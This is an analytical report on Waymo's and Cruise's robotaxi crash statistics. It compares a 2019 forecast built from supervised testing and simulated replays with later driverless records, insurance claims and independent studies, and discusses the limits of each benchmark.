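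The short replays also left out what happens after the first impact, since Waymo judged each simulated crash by that impact and did not model any second collision. It defended this with national crash data showing that, in areas like its own, 99% of collisions that began between two vehicles, and 95% of the fatal ones, had no later impact worse than the first. This supports the severity estimates, but the data comes from human drivers, who usually stop after a crash and look at what has happened. It doesn't show how an automated driving system behaves after an impact.

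Waymo's result also depended on its safety drivers. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. It expected them to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers do. Uber's operator in Tempe did the same job under much looser supervision. Because safety drivers' attentiveness varies between companies, nobody could use Waymo's ratio of 47 to 20 to scale up another company's crash count, such as Cruise's.

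The ratio may not hold for Waymo from one year to the next. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that people's ability to supervise a car changes in complex ways as the car improves, and that their chance of success depends on the kinds of failure they face. Supervision also adds noise in both directions, because people sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes fail to take over when they should. Waymo's replays deal well with the needless takeovers by showing that nothing would have happened. But a danger that the safety driver missed is counted among the 47 only if the van actually touched something, not if everyone got through by luck.

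And all of this came from one suburban area, so the results give no direct estimate for a dense city such as San Francisco.

### How outsiders read the figures

The most enthusiastic response was *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety* (Templeton, 2020), which argued that Waymo should immediately deploy at scale in simple suburbs because each month of delay would lead to more deaths later. Brad Templeton was a writer who had gone through the company's safety-driver training eight years earlier. When a reader asked how much Waymo and Google stock he held, he replied that his holdings were his own business and too small to affect his opinion.

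Templeton's numbers are less favorable to Waymo than his title. He estimated that a good human driver would have 40 to 60 contacts of all sizes in 6.1 million miles, and Waymo had 47. He also accepted that the Phoenix suburbs were easier than average to drive in. The case for "superhuman" therefore depends on his view that none of the contacts was clearly Waymo's fault. But the judgments of fault were largely Waymo's own, and Templeton thought the van might share some blame in a few cases, including the two lane changes.

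He also calculated that the 17 S1 events implied fewer than two modest injuries, compared with about six for human drivers. Seventeen times 10% is 1.7, but Waymo defined S1 as *at least* a 10% chance of injury, so 1.7 is the minimum consistent with its classification. Crashes that set off airbags probably carry a risk higher than 10%.

Waymo was more careful about comparisons with people. According to the Daily Herald's *Waymo seeks to calm doubts about driverless cars with data trove*, it warned reporters against them because its count included trivial contacts and its miles came from selected roads. Schwall and colleagues note that people don't report an estimated 60% of property-damage crashes to the police, and that a pedestrian walking into a parked van would never appear in police statistics. They found that the vans compared favorably with people in studies that continuously record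 ordinary driving, but said that valid comparisons of this kind were very hard to make.

The company also emphasized fault on the press call. Schwall told reporters that all 47 incidents involved errors or violations by other road users, the Daily Herald reported, although Waymo's paper says "nearly all". But fault matters little for predicting what happens without a safety driver, because the other drivers who ran stop signs in 2019 would still be on the road. In 27 cases a safety driver avoided a collision that the software would have had. Templeton concluded that the software was not yet as good as the safety drivers, though he didn't think a first version had to be. Schwall said that Waymo studied such cases and used them to refine the software.

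Residents had told Reuters that the vans stopped too often and risked being hit from behind, Insurance Journal reported. Traffic law would nearly always blame the driver behind, but an unusually cautious van could still provoke crashes that a typical human driver wouldn't have had. Templeton raised this possibility but wrote that Waymo had looked for such an effect and did not believe it was causing a significant number of crashes. For rear-end contacts, at least, the supervised record was a fairly direct guide to driverless operation. Fourteen of the 16 physically happened with or without a safety driver aboard, so whatever their cause, there was little reason to expect them to stop when the driver left.

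VentureBeat objected to what Waymo had chosen to publish. Waymo's taxi service had started in 2018, but the paper began in 2019 and left out earlier accidents. It also left out the other places where Waymo was testing, some of which had harder weather. No outside body had vetted the figures, which left Waymo "wiggle room to underreport or misrepresent" its performance, though nothing in the coverage suggests that it did either. The 29 simulated outcomes were the part of the record that outsiders most needed to check and were least able to, because simulated collisions were recorded only in Waymo's logs, while a real one might also leave a police report or an insurance claim.

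### The other tests behind the decision

Waymo responded to the limits of its road data by saying it had never relied on that data alone. On the same day it released a second paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, which set out how it decided whether a system was ready to drive without a person. *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020), which announced both papers, divides the safety work into hardware, driving behavior and operations. Hardware covers the base vehicle, the sensors, and the backup steering, computers and power supplies. Operations include the remote staff who can confirm what a van has detected, and a field safety program that collects concerns from employees, riders and the public.

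Waymo described several methods for assessing driving behavior. Hazard analysis looks for ways the system could fail so that engineers can design against them. Scenario-based testing puts the software through chosen situations, on a closed track or in simulation. "Simulated deployments" estimate how the system would perform over many ordinary miles. The replay study of the Phoenix takeovers was one of two such methods. An internal Waymo Safety Board helped resolve safety issues and approve new activities.

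Scenario testing was meant to fill the largest gap in the road data, the rare severe crash. A fleet might drive for years before it met enough drivers running red lights at high speed, but a test team can stage such cases. In 2020, VentureBeat reported, Waymo had thousands of scenarios in which only immediate braking or steering would avoid a collision. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the procedure in more detail. Waymo runs a candidate version of the software in simulation through scenarios built for the area where it will drive, then compares the results with acceptance criteria. It also checks for abilities that have become worse since earlier versions and compares the findings with those of its other methods, which can lead it to change the scope or scale of a driverless service.

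This division of work is sensible because no practical amount of supervised driving would have settled the question of severe injuries. But scenario tests can only cover situations that engineers have imagined or found in their records. Road driving can produce situations nobody expected, and Waymo added each takeover to its scenario library so that future software would face the same situation. Even so, both methods could miss a situation that no engineer imagined and that safety drivers always steered around early.

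The announcement gave numerical results only for the road miles, so outsiders could not judge how much weight the other methods deserved. Waymo published those results about three weeks after it opened its driverless service to the general public on October 8.

The readiness framework evaluated three abilities: avoiding incidents with other road users, completing trips without a driver and obeying the rules of the road. The 47 contacts are evidence about the first, but Schwall and colleagues published no figures for the other two. Their count would not have included a van that stopped safely in a traffic lane and waited there for help because it had no way to continue, unless something touched it.

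## Did Waymo's record without drivers match the prediction?

Waymo's 2019 driving near Phoenix implied that, without human intervention, its vans would have had 7.7 contacts per million miles, including 1.3 that would have set off an airbag in one of the vehicles. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody aboard able to take over. Early on, they had more contacts per mile than predicted, but over the whole distance they had far fewer airbag crashes per mile than predicted.

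### From one million miles to 271 million

Victor and colleagues at Waymo described the start of this record in *Safety Performance of the Waymo Rider-Only Automated Driving System at One Million Miles* (2023). They counted 20 contacts and no reported injuries. The Waymo vehicle was stationary in 55% of the contacts, and 40% involved parking.

The lack of injuries is weaker evidence than it sounds. In its next study, Waymo estimated that human drivers average 2.80 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about a 6% chance of covering a million miles without an injury crash.

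The next study, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles through October 2023. It reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, based on three crashes, with a 95% Poisson interval from 0.09 to 1.2. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, also by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles, which included enough crashes to sort into eleven types. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer intersection crashes than human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

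The current figures come from Waymo's public data hub, which the company updated in September 2026 with crashes through June. The crash counts below are derived from the hub's percentages. For example, Waymo reports 357 fewer airbag-deployment crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 81.68%. That implies about 437 crashes for human drivers and 80 for Waymo.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Difference |
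|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | −95% |

The rise from 0.41 to 0.67 injury crashes per million miles doesn't show that the cars got worse. The earlier figure was based on three crashes, and Waymo (2025) notes that in October 2024 it began counting injuries of unknown severity, which raised its rate.

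### The forecast and the outcome

| Per million miles | Forecast from 2019 | Driverless record |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts of any kind | 7.7 (5.7 to 10.2) | 20 in the first million (12.2 to 30.9) |
| Airbag-level crashes, Phoenix | 1.3 (0.6 to 2.6) | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.44) |
| Airbag-level crashes, all cities | 1.3 (0.6 to 2.6) | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) |

No interval in the middle column overlaps the one beside it, so chance is unlikely to explain either miss. The size of the airbag-level miss is uncertain because the forecast is based on only eight such events. In Phoenix, the forecast rate was 4.3 times the driverless rate, but the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 10.

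A prediction based only on the physical crashes, without the simulated ones, would have been closer. The vans had three airbag-level crashes in 6.1 million miles, or 0.5 per million miles. Two happened with a safety driver aboard and one without. The closer match would have been luck, because two errors partly canceled out. Leaving out the crashes that safety drivers averted made the estimate too low for the 2019 vans, but assuming that the later driverless cars would perform like those vans skewed the prediction in the other direction.

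The hub's benchmark for human drivers in Phoenix is 1.32 airbag crashes per million miles, almost exactly the rate that Waymo's replays implied for its own software. Either the 2019 software was about as prone to airbag crashes as the average local driver, or the replays overstated its crash risk.

### Why there were fewer airbag crashes

San Francisco's harder streets can't explain why Waymo's rate was lower than predicted, because they should have raised it. The human benchmark for airbag crashes is higher there, at 1.93 per million miles compared with 1.32 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates are nearly equal, at 0.32 in San Francisco and 0.30 in Phoenix. Its Phoenix service has also spread well beyond the suburbs in the 2019 study, so even the Phoenix comparison doesn't cover identical streets.

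Differences in definitions could account for some of the gap. Both counts include crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, which makes them unusually easy to compare. But five of the eight airbag-level events in the forecast were simulated, and Schwall and colleagues assumed that front airbags deployed once a crash changed a vehicle's speed by 10 mph. Real airbags deploy at varying thresholds, so some of the five crashes might not have set one off. The hub also leaves out crashes in which the Waymo was properly parked or nothing touched it, although few of those would involve an airbag.

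There is better evidence that the cars improved. Waymo's explanation of its statistics mentions that an earlier version of the hub listed 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Subtracting those from today's totals leaves 46 crashes in about 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. The rate roughly halved, and chance alone would very rarely produce a drop that large. The mix of cities also changed, but their rates are so similar that this can't have mattered much.

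Improvement after the driver left doesn't explain the whole gap between the forecast and the record. Even the earlier rate of 0.48 was well under half the forecast, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. The rest could come from progress between 2019 and the main driverless years, when Waymo also replaced its Chrysler minivans with electric Jaguars that had newer sensors, or the replays could have overestimated the rate.

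Splitting the airbag crashes by type only partly answers the question. The hub's categories aren't identical to the 2020 paper's, so the rows match only roughly.

| Type of airbag-level crash | Events in 2019 forecast | Forecast per million miles | Driverless crashes | Driverless per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 2 (both physical) | 0.33 (0.04 to 1.2) | 34 | 0.13 (0.09 to 0.18) |
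| Angled or intersection | 5 (4 simulated) | 0.82 (0.27 to 1.9) | 12 | 0.04 (0.02 to 0.08) |
| Head-on | 1 (simulated) | 0.16 (0.004 to 0.9) | 9 | 0.03 (0.02 to 0.06) |
| Single vehicle | 0 | 0 (0 to 0.6) | 0 | 0 (0 to 0.01) |
| Secondary crash | Not simulated | – | 19 | 0.07 (0.04 to 0.11) |

The rear-end forecast, which was based entirely on real crashes, is statistically compatible with what happened. The main error was in the forecast for angled crashes, which was based mostly on simulated events. The driverless fleet had 12 airbag-level angled crashes by June 2026, while the forecast rate would have produced more than 220.

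That pattern fits a simulator that exaggerated the danger of people running stop signs or turning across the van's path. It fits improved software equally well, because software can be improved to brake earlier for a truck that isn't stopping but can do little about a driver who hits the van from behind. Waymo could separate the two explanations by replaying the 27 averted contacts with its current software. If most of the collisions disappeared, improved software would be enough to explain the pattern. Waymo could also make a new forecast from supervised miles and compare it with driverless miles on the same software version.

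The last row covers secondary crashes, which the replays left out. In these crashes, the Waymo is caught up in somebody else's collision or in a second impact. They make up nearly a quarter of the driverless airbag crashes.

### Why there were more contacts

Parking most likely explains why the first million miles had 20 contacts of any kind when the forecast was 7.7. Without the eight parking-related contacts, 12 remain, with an interval of 6.2 to 21, which includes the forecast. The 2019 study's nearest equivalent to a parking category was contact with a reversing vehicle, and it recorded only two of those in six times the distance.

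A van with an operator may have done less parking by itself. The operator could take over at the end of a shift or in a crowded lot, and the driving that followed would not have counted as automated. A driverless taxi has to do all of that on its own. The first million miles also included San Francisco, where more cars are close enough to scrape. Parking, denser streets and changes in the service probably all contributed, but the published totals don't show how much each one did.

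A larger sample can't settle the matter either, because the federal reporting rules changed. Until June 2025, companies had to report crashes with any property damage. According to Waymo, a crash without injury now has to be reported only if the damage exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated car did the striking. If another driver taps a stopped Waymo and causes $300 of damage, the crash no longer has to be reported, but it does if the Waymo taps a stopped car. No data on human drivers follow the new rule, so Waymo dropped its comparison of minor crashes.

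Waymo's record counts against the prediction, but not necessarily against its ability to prevent injuries, because many of the crashes were minor. In 41% of the crashes Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

### What the supervised record got right

In 2019, the most common physical contact was another driver running into the back of the van, and that continued. Front-to-rear crashes account for 88 of the 183 injury crashes on the hub.

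Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed the crash reports. From mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026, driverless Waymos had 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including 24 at a stop sign or traffic light. In another 24, a vehicle or a cyclist ran into the Waymo from some other direction. Only four involved mixed or unclear fault in a collision with the Waymo, and the site's writers thought Waymo could have prevented few of the 78. They relied on Waymo's descriptions of the crashes, so the finding is less independent than it looks, although a rear-end crash at a red light is hard to misrepresent.

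The driverless record matched some of the zeros in the supervised record but not others. No van had left the road or hit a fixed object in 2019, and the driverless fleet has had no single-vehicle airbag crashes in 271 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had about 54. No van had struck a pedestrian or cyclist either, but the hub lists seven crashes that injured pedestrians and nine that injured cyclists. At that combined rate, a fleet would average 0.36 such crashes over 6.1 million miles and have a 70% chance of having none, so a clean supervised record was likely even for a system that would eventually injure people.

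### How to build a human driver for comparison

Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles has to be compared with the rate human drivers would have had on the same streets. Nobody records that rate directly, so Waymo estimates it by dividing the number of crashed vehicles in state police records by the miles people drove. Both figures cover passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties Waymo serves.

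The human benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes so that it can be compared with Waymo's rate. In a collision, Waymo knows only its own car's miles, so its rate is per vehicle. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100. Nationally, police records for 2022 give 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

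Waymo then weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there, since dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figure to account for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which are 32% of the total by a federal estimate. Without that increase, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles. Waymo's advantage would shrink, but its rate would still be 74% lower.

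Some weaknesses are harder to quantify. The 32% is a national estimate, but reporting habits differ between cities. The mileage data are yearly averages, so Waymo can't adjust for people crashing more often late at night. If robotaxis do an unusually large share of their driving then, the benchmark understates how often humans would crash driving at the same hours.

The average driver is also a low standard in some respects, because the average includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo models a sober, attentive driver in its simulations, but no one knows how many miles such drivers cover, so it can't calculate a crash rate for them. Insurance data partly show how much car age matters. In a study of 25 million driverless miles led by the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo reports 90% fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer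 than for all human-driven cars. The two figures are close, so newer safety equipment evidently accounts for little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

Robotaxis sometimes drive empty, which could lower their injury count. Airbag deployments are a check on this, because a Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard. They have deployed in 0.05 crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 1.06.

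The contact rule is more questionable. Police records omit vehicles that nothing touched, so the hub omits them too. In October 2025, a Waymo stopped in a lane of US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. Understanding AI reported that an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing hit the Waymo, so the rule excludes it. The same rule applies to human drivers, but if robotaxis stop in awkward places more often than people do, a contact-based comparison will miss some of the harm.

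### The insurers' count

Quartz (2026) reported calls for more independent evaluation because much of the available data comes from Waymo. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, published a study led by its statistician Eric Teoh. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) summarizes the study.

Teoh's team used the federal crash reports that automated vehicle companies filed from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents where the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred. This left 736 crashes. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted any crash in which an airbag deployed, but not those in which someone complained of pain but left the scene.

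Only 22% of the crashes passed. Waymo had 89 of these, including 64 in driverless operation over about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles (interval 1.0 to 1.6). For comparison, the researchers used 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places.

Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81% below the human rate, almost the same as the hub's 82%. The two teams decided separately which reports to count, so their agreement is good support for Waymo's injury figures, though both depended on the company for the mileage and the original reports.

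The institute's figures and Waymo's differ in San Francisco. The institute found 35% fewer reportable crashes there, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small. Waymo's hub reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, whereas the institute's total includes crashes that only damaged property. Waymo also adjusts for the busy neighborhoods where its cars drive.

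Waymo stopped displaying police-reported crashes on the hub in June 2025, partly because Californians systematically underreport collisions that only damage property, which makes human drivers look better than they are. It kept those results in its downloads. Underreporting is a reasonable concern, but it can't by itself explain why San Francisco is so different, since Los Angeles is in California too. Waymo's advantage in minor crashes may really be smaller in San Francisco.

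David Harkey, the institute's president, accepted that the cars were safer "on a limited scale" but said the federal data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". People had to read and classify hundreds of reports for the study, which appeared a year and a half after its data ended. In the meantime, Waymo drove several times as many miles as the study covered.

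### Do small bumps forecast bad crashes?

Severe crashes are so rare that it would be useful for a robotaxi company to estimate their number from its count of minor crashes. This would work if the ratio between the two were fixed. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer who proposed in 1931 that for every major injury at work there are about 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. People draw these proportions as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

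Victor and colleagues discussed the triangle and its critics in connection with Waymo's first million miles. The main criticism is that minor and severe accidents often have different causes, so a count of one is a poor guide to the other.

Waymo's later record supports the critics. The 2019 forecast had 47 contacts and eight airbag-level events, or about six contacts for each airbag-level event. At that ratio, the 20 contacts in the first million driverless miles would imply 3.4 airbag crashes per million miles, about seven times the actual rate over the first 71.1 million. Proportions from human drivers don't transfer well to Waymo either. By the hub's figures, people have about 18 injury crashes for each one with a serious injury or death. At that rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. If ten were the true average, the chance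 of three or fewer would be about 1%.

Both extrapolations overestimated the danger, but the next one may not. A company could train its cars to stop scraping bollards without fixing a rare mistake that kills people.

The triangle fits better within a single type of crash. In rear-end collisions, human drivers have about one airbag crash for every three injury crashes, and Waymo's ratio is similar, with 34 airbag crashes and 88 injury crashes. But Waymo has a different mix of crashes. Intersection crashes, which are more violent, make up about 39% of the human injury benchmark but only 8% of Waymo's injury crashes. Schwall and colleagues suggested in 2020 that minor events might be informative about severe ones if the analysis accounted for how the vehicles collided, and on this evidence they were right. Minor rear-end crashes can help predict severe rear-end crashes, but not crashes at intersections.

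### How much the miles prove about deaths

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, examines how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. US roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

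Measuring the death rate to within 20% is harder still. It requires a record of about 96 deaths, because the relative margin of error shrinks with the square root of the count (1.96 ÷ √96 = 0.2). At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not answer the question before the cars went into use.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance in their zero-death calculation, but the record includes at least three fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of these, so the total comes from scattered reports. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents, lists one in San Francisco in January 2025. That September, according to Understanding AI, a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo turning into a parking lot, was thrown in front of another car, and died in the hospital. On August 7,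 2026, an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian, who was thrown into a Waymo and died (Ardary, 2026, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*).

Two of the three fatal crashes happened before the hub's June 2026 cutoff. Two in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.7 per 100 million miles, with an interval from 0.09 to 2.7. Kalra and Paddock's human figure is well inside that interval, so the fleet could be much safer than human drivers or twice as deadly. The comparison is also rough because the human figure counts deaths per mile on all American roads, including rural highways, while Waymo's counts fatal crashes involving its cars per mile on city streets.

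Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough to test its death rate. It points to other evidence, including a study in which it reconstructed real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results again come from simulations, which depend on how the company models other people.

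The broader category of serious injury or death gives a firmer result, with three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Deaths may not have fallen in the same proportion, because if the two fatal crashes before July 2026 both meet the hub's criteria, they account for two of those three. In November 2026 a speeding driver hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix and suffered life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. Because the total is so small, that one crash could raise the count of serious crashes by a third.

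With three fatal crashes, the distance needed to pass Kalra and Paddock's test rises from 275 million miles to about 710 million. Waymo (2026) reported a total of more than 220 million miles through the end of March, and Waymo drove roughly 50 million more by the end of June. At that pace it would reach 710 million in the second half of 2028 if there were no fourth fatal crash. By then, much of the total would have been driven with software that Waymo had long since replaced.

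## Did crash rates rise when the safety driver left?

The ideal test would compare one company's crashes per mile before and after its safety drivers left, on the same streets and with the same software. No company has published the data needed for this. The nearest substitute for San Francisco is a study by Chen and Shladover, sponsored by the California DMV. They compared driverless Waymo and Cruise cars with supervised test cars and with people driving for Uber, leaving out freeways. The intervals below are calculated from their counts.

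| San Francisco fleet | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | 95% Poisson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139.0 million | 2,158 | 15.5 | 14.9 to 16.2 |
| Supervised test cars, four companies, 2020–2022 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 | 13.3 to 18.5 |
| Waymo driverless, pilot permit | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 | 7.7 to 23.6 |
| Cruise driverless, pilot permit | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 | 38.6 to 85.2 |
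| Cruise driverless, deployment permit | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 | 37.2 to 102 |

Cruise's cars crashed at nearly the same rate under both permits. Across the two permits, they had 44 crashes in 727,000 miles, or 60.5 per million miles (95% interval 44 to 81). At the supervised rate, the cars would have had about 11 crashes over that distance, and the chance of 44 or more would have been less than one in a billion.

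Waymo had 14 crashes without a safety driver, compared with almost 16 expected at the supervised rate. If the rate hadn't changed, chance alone would produce 14 or fewer about 40% of the time, so there is no sign of a change. But the interval is wide enough that removing the driver could have halved Waymo's crash rate or raised it by half.

### One supervised rate for four companies

The supervised figure pools Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Lyft, which stopped testing in June 2021. Chen and Shladover note that these systems were at different stages of development. The fourfold gap is therefore between Cruise's driverless cars and an average of several companies' supervised cars. Cruise's crash rate could have risen when the safety drivers left, or it could have been higher than the other companies' all along.

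The older California figures support the second explanation. The driverless rates of 60.5 for Cruise and 14.1 for Waymo are close to the supervised rates of 67 and 15 that Song and colleagues found for 2015 to 2019, so there is no jump when each company is compared with its own past. The comparison is crude because the supervised cars ran software that was years older and drove across the whole state.

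The pooled rate may also be too low. Chen and Shladover identified the San Francisco crashes by the city named on each crash form, but they describe no similar step for the supervised miles, and the DMV's mileage files list miles by company and month. If the 9.2 million miles include testing elsewhere in California, the true supervised rate in San Francisco was higher than 15.7. But it would match Cruise's driverless rate only if about 2.4 million of those miles were driven in the city.

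In 26 of the 145 supervised crashes, the safety driver had taken over just before the impact. Chen and Shladover counted these against the system because it had been driving until moments earlier. That is sensible for a record of supervised testing, but the takeover may have caused a few of these crashes. Excluding all 26 lowers the supervised rate to 12.9 crashes per million miles, which puts Waymo's driverless rate slightly above the supervised rate instead of slightly below it. Cruise's driverless rate is far above the supervised rate either way.

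The table leaves out the crashes that safety drivers prevented, which could matter much more. For the same system to have 15.7 crashes per million miles with a safety driver and 60.5 without one, the drivers would have had to prevent about three-quarters of its crashes. In Waymo's replays, the share was 57% near Phoenix in 2019, so three-quarters is high but not absurd. However, the test car was stopped in half of San Francisco's supervised crashes, so a safety driver could have done little to prevent those.

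Differences in reporting rules have less effect here. The supervised crashes came from DMV forms and the driverless ones mostly from federal reports, and both had low reporting thresholds at the time. Reporting differs more in the comparison with Uber, because Uber's drivers may not tell the company about every scrape. Any unreported crashes would make Cruise look worse beside Uber than it should and strengthen the finding that Waymo's rate was no higher than Uber's.

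Time of day is harder to adjust for. Driverless cars did more of their driving at night, which Chen and Shladover consider an advantage because fewer other people are on the road. But Autonomous Vehicle International quotes the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, a group of state safety offices, as saying that crash risk is higher late at night and at weekends, when more people drive impaired. Both can be right, because emptier streets make parking scrapes less likely while drunk drivers cause more of the violent crashes. Nobody can say which effect was larger in San Francisco without knowing how many miles the cars drove at each hour.

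The injury figures don't show Cruise's jump in crashes. Injuries occurred in 23 of the supervised crashes, or 2.5 per million miles. Cruise's driverless cars had two injury crashes, or 2.8 per million miles, with an interval from 0.3 to 9.9. Waymo's had none. Most of Cruise's extra crashes were evidently minor, although reports don't always mention injuries to people outside the test car.

### Cruise's first million miles

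Cruise published a much more favorable comparison, which Chen and Shladover describe and criticize. The company claimed that its cars had 65% fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, including 94% fewer in which the vehicle was the primary contributor and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

The human benchmark came from a University of Michigan paper that combined two studies of leased ride-hail cars. The university's team followed 1,149 cars for more than five million miles and estimated 36.2 crashes per million miles. Virginia Tech followed 89 cars for about half a million miles and found 50.5. The combined estimate was one crash per 15,414 miles, or 64.9 per million, which is higher than either study's figure.

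A combined estimate can be higher than either study's own if each study missed crashes that the other included. But Chen and Shladover suspected that some crashes were counted twice because their two records didn't quite match. They also objected that the paper had a "high confidence" crash rate for a small part of the city but used a different, higher one for San Francisco as a whole. Double counting and the higher rate would both make Cruise look better relative to human drivers. The injury comparison also used a low threshold, counting any impact at 5 mph or more as a meaningful risk.

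Cruise's claim implies that its cars had about 23 crashes per million miles, 65% below 64.9. That is 37% lower than the Michigan team's estimate for human drivers, 55% lower than Virginia Tech's and 46% higher than the rate Uber reported. Cruise could be much safer than human drivers or noticeably more dangerous, depending on which estimate of the human crash rate one accepts.

The implied 23 is also far below Chen and Shladover's 60.5, and their mileage figure may explain part of the difference. They took Cruise's driverless crashes in San Francisco from the federal file but the miles from the utilities commission, whose figures cover driving under its passenger permits. Any driverless testing outside those permits would have added crashes without adding miles. They count 727,000 miles for Cruise through August 2023, although the company had already published results for its first million.

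If the 44 crashes happened over a million miles, Cruise's rate was 44 per million, still nearly three times the pooled supervised rate of 15.7. The rates would match if the crashes had happened over 2.8 million miles. If Cruise's own figure of 23 per million is right, the increase over 15.7 is small enough that chance might explain it. The study is therefore good evidence that Cruise's published driverless record was worse than Waymo's, but weak evidence about how much of the difference appeared when the safety drivers left.

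### Insurance claims with and without a safety driver

Waymo's insurance claims allow a comparison within one company. In *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2023) analyzed claims from Phoenix and San Francisco between January 2018 and August 2023. The team, from Waymo and Swiss Re, separated Waymo's miles into manual driving by employees, supervised testing and driverless operation.

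They used third-party liability claims, in which somebody asks to be paid for damage or injury that another driver caused. They counted only claims that had ended in a payment or were likely to. If somebody hits a stationary Waymo from behind, there usually wouldn't be such a claim against Waymo. Counting only these claims therefore excludes many of the bumps that a safety driver can't prevent, and a larger share of the remaining crashes are ones for which Waymo was at least partly to blame.

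| Who was driving | Miles | Property damage claims per million miles (95% interval) | Injury claims per million miles (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo employee, by hand | 14.4 million | 2.22 (1.52 to 3.13) | 0.55 (0.24 to 1.09) |
| System with a safety driver | 35.2 million | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.37) | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.25) |
| System alone | 3.9 million | 0.78 (0.16 to 2.27) | 0 (0 to 0.95) |

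Waymo's rate of property damage claims was 4.6 times as high without a safety driver as with one. Swiss Re estimated that human drivers living in the same areas had 3.2 to 3.3 property damage claims and 1.0 to 1.1 injury claims per million miles. Compared with those drivers, Waymo's cars had 95% fewer property damage claims with a safety driver aboard and 76% fewer without one. The driverless cars had no injury claims. Waymo (2023) announced the study with only the driverless figures, which are accurate but omit the larger reduction with a safety driver.

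The rates imply only three driverless property damage claims and six supervised ones. If the true rates were equal, there would be about a 5% chance that three or more of the nine claims involved driverless cars. This suggests a real difference but is far from proving one. The mix of cities probably doesn't explain the higher driverless rate, because Swiss Re adjusted the human rate to where each set of miles was driven, and the two adjusted rates differed by only 3%. The age of the software doesn't easily explain it either, since the supervised miles go back to 2018 and should include older, weaker versions.

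The absence of injury claims doesn't show whether the claim rate changed. At the supervised rate, a fleet driving 3.9 million miles would average a third of a claim and have a 72% chance of having none.

The gap between driverless and supervised claim rates narrowed when Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) extended the analysis to 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports nine property damage claims and two injury claims over those miles. The property damage rate fell to 0.36 per million miles, about twice the supervised rate, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in eight. The injury rate was 0.08 per million miles, almost the same as with safety drivers aboard.

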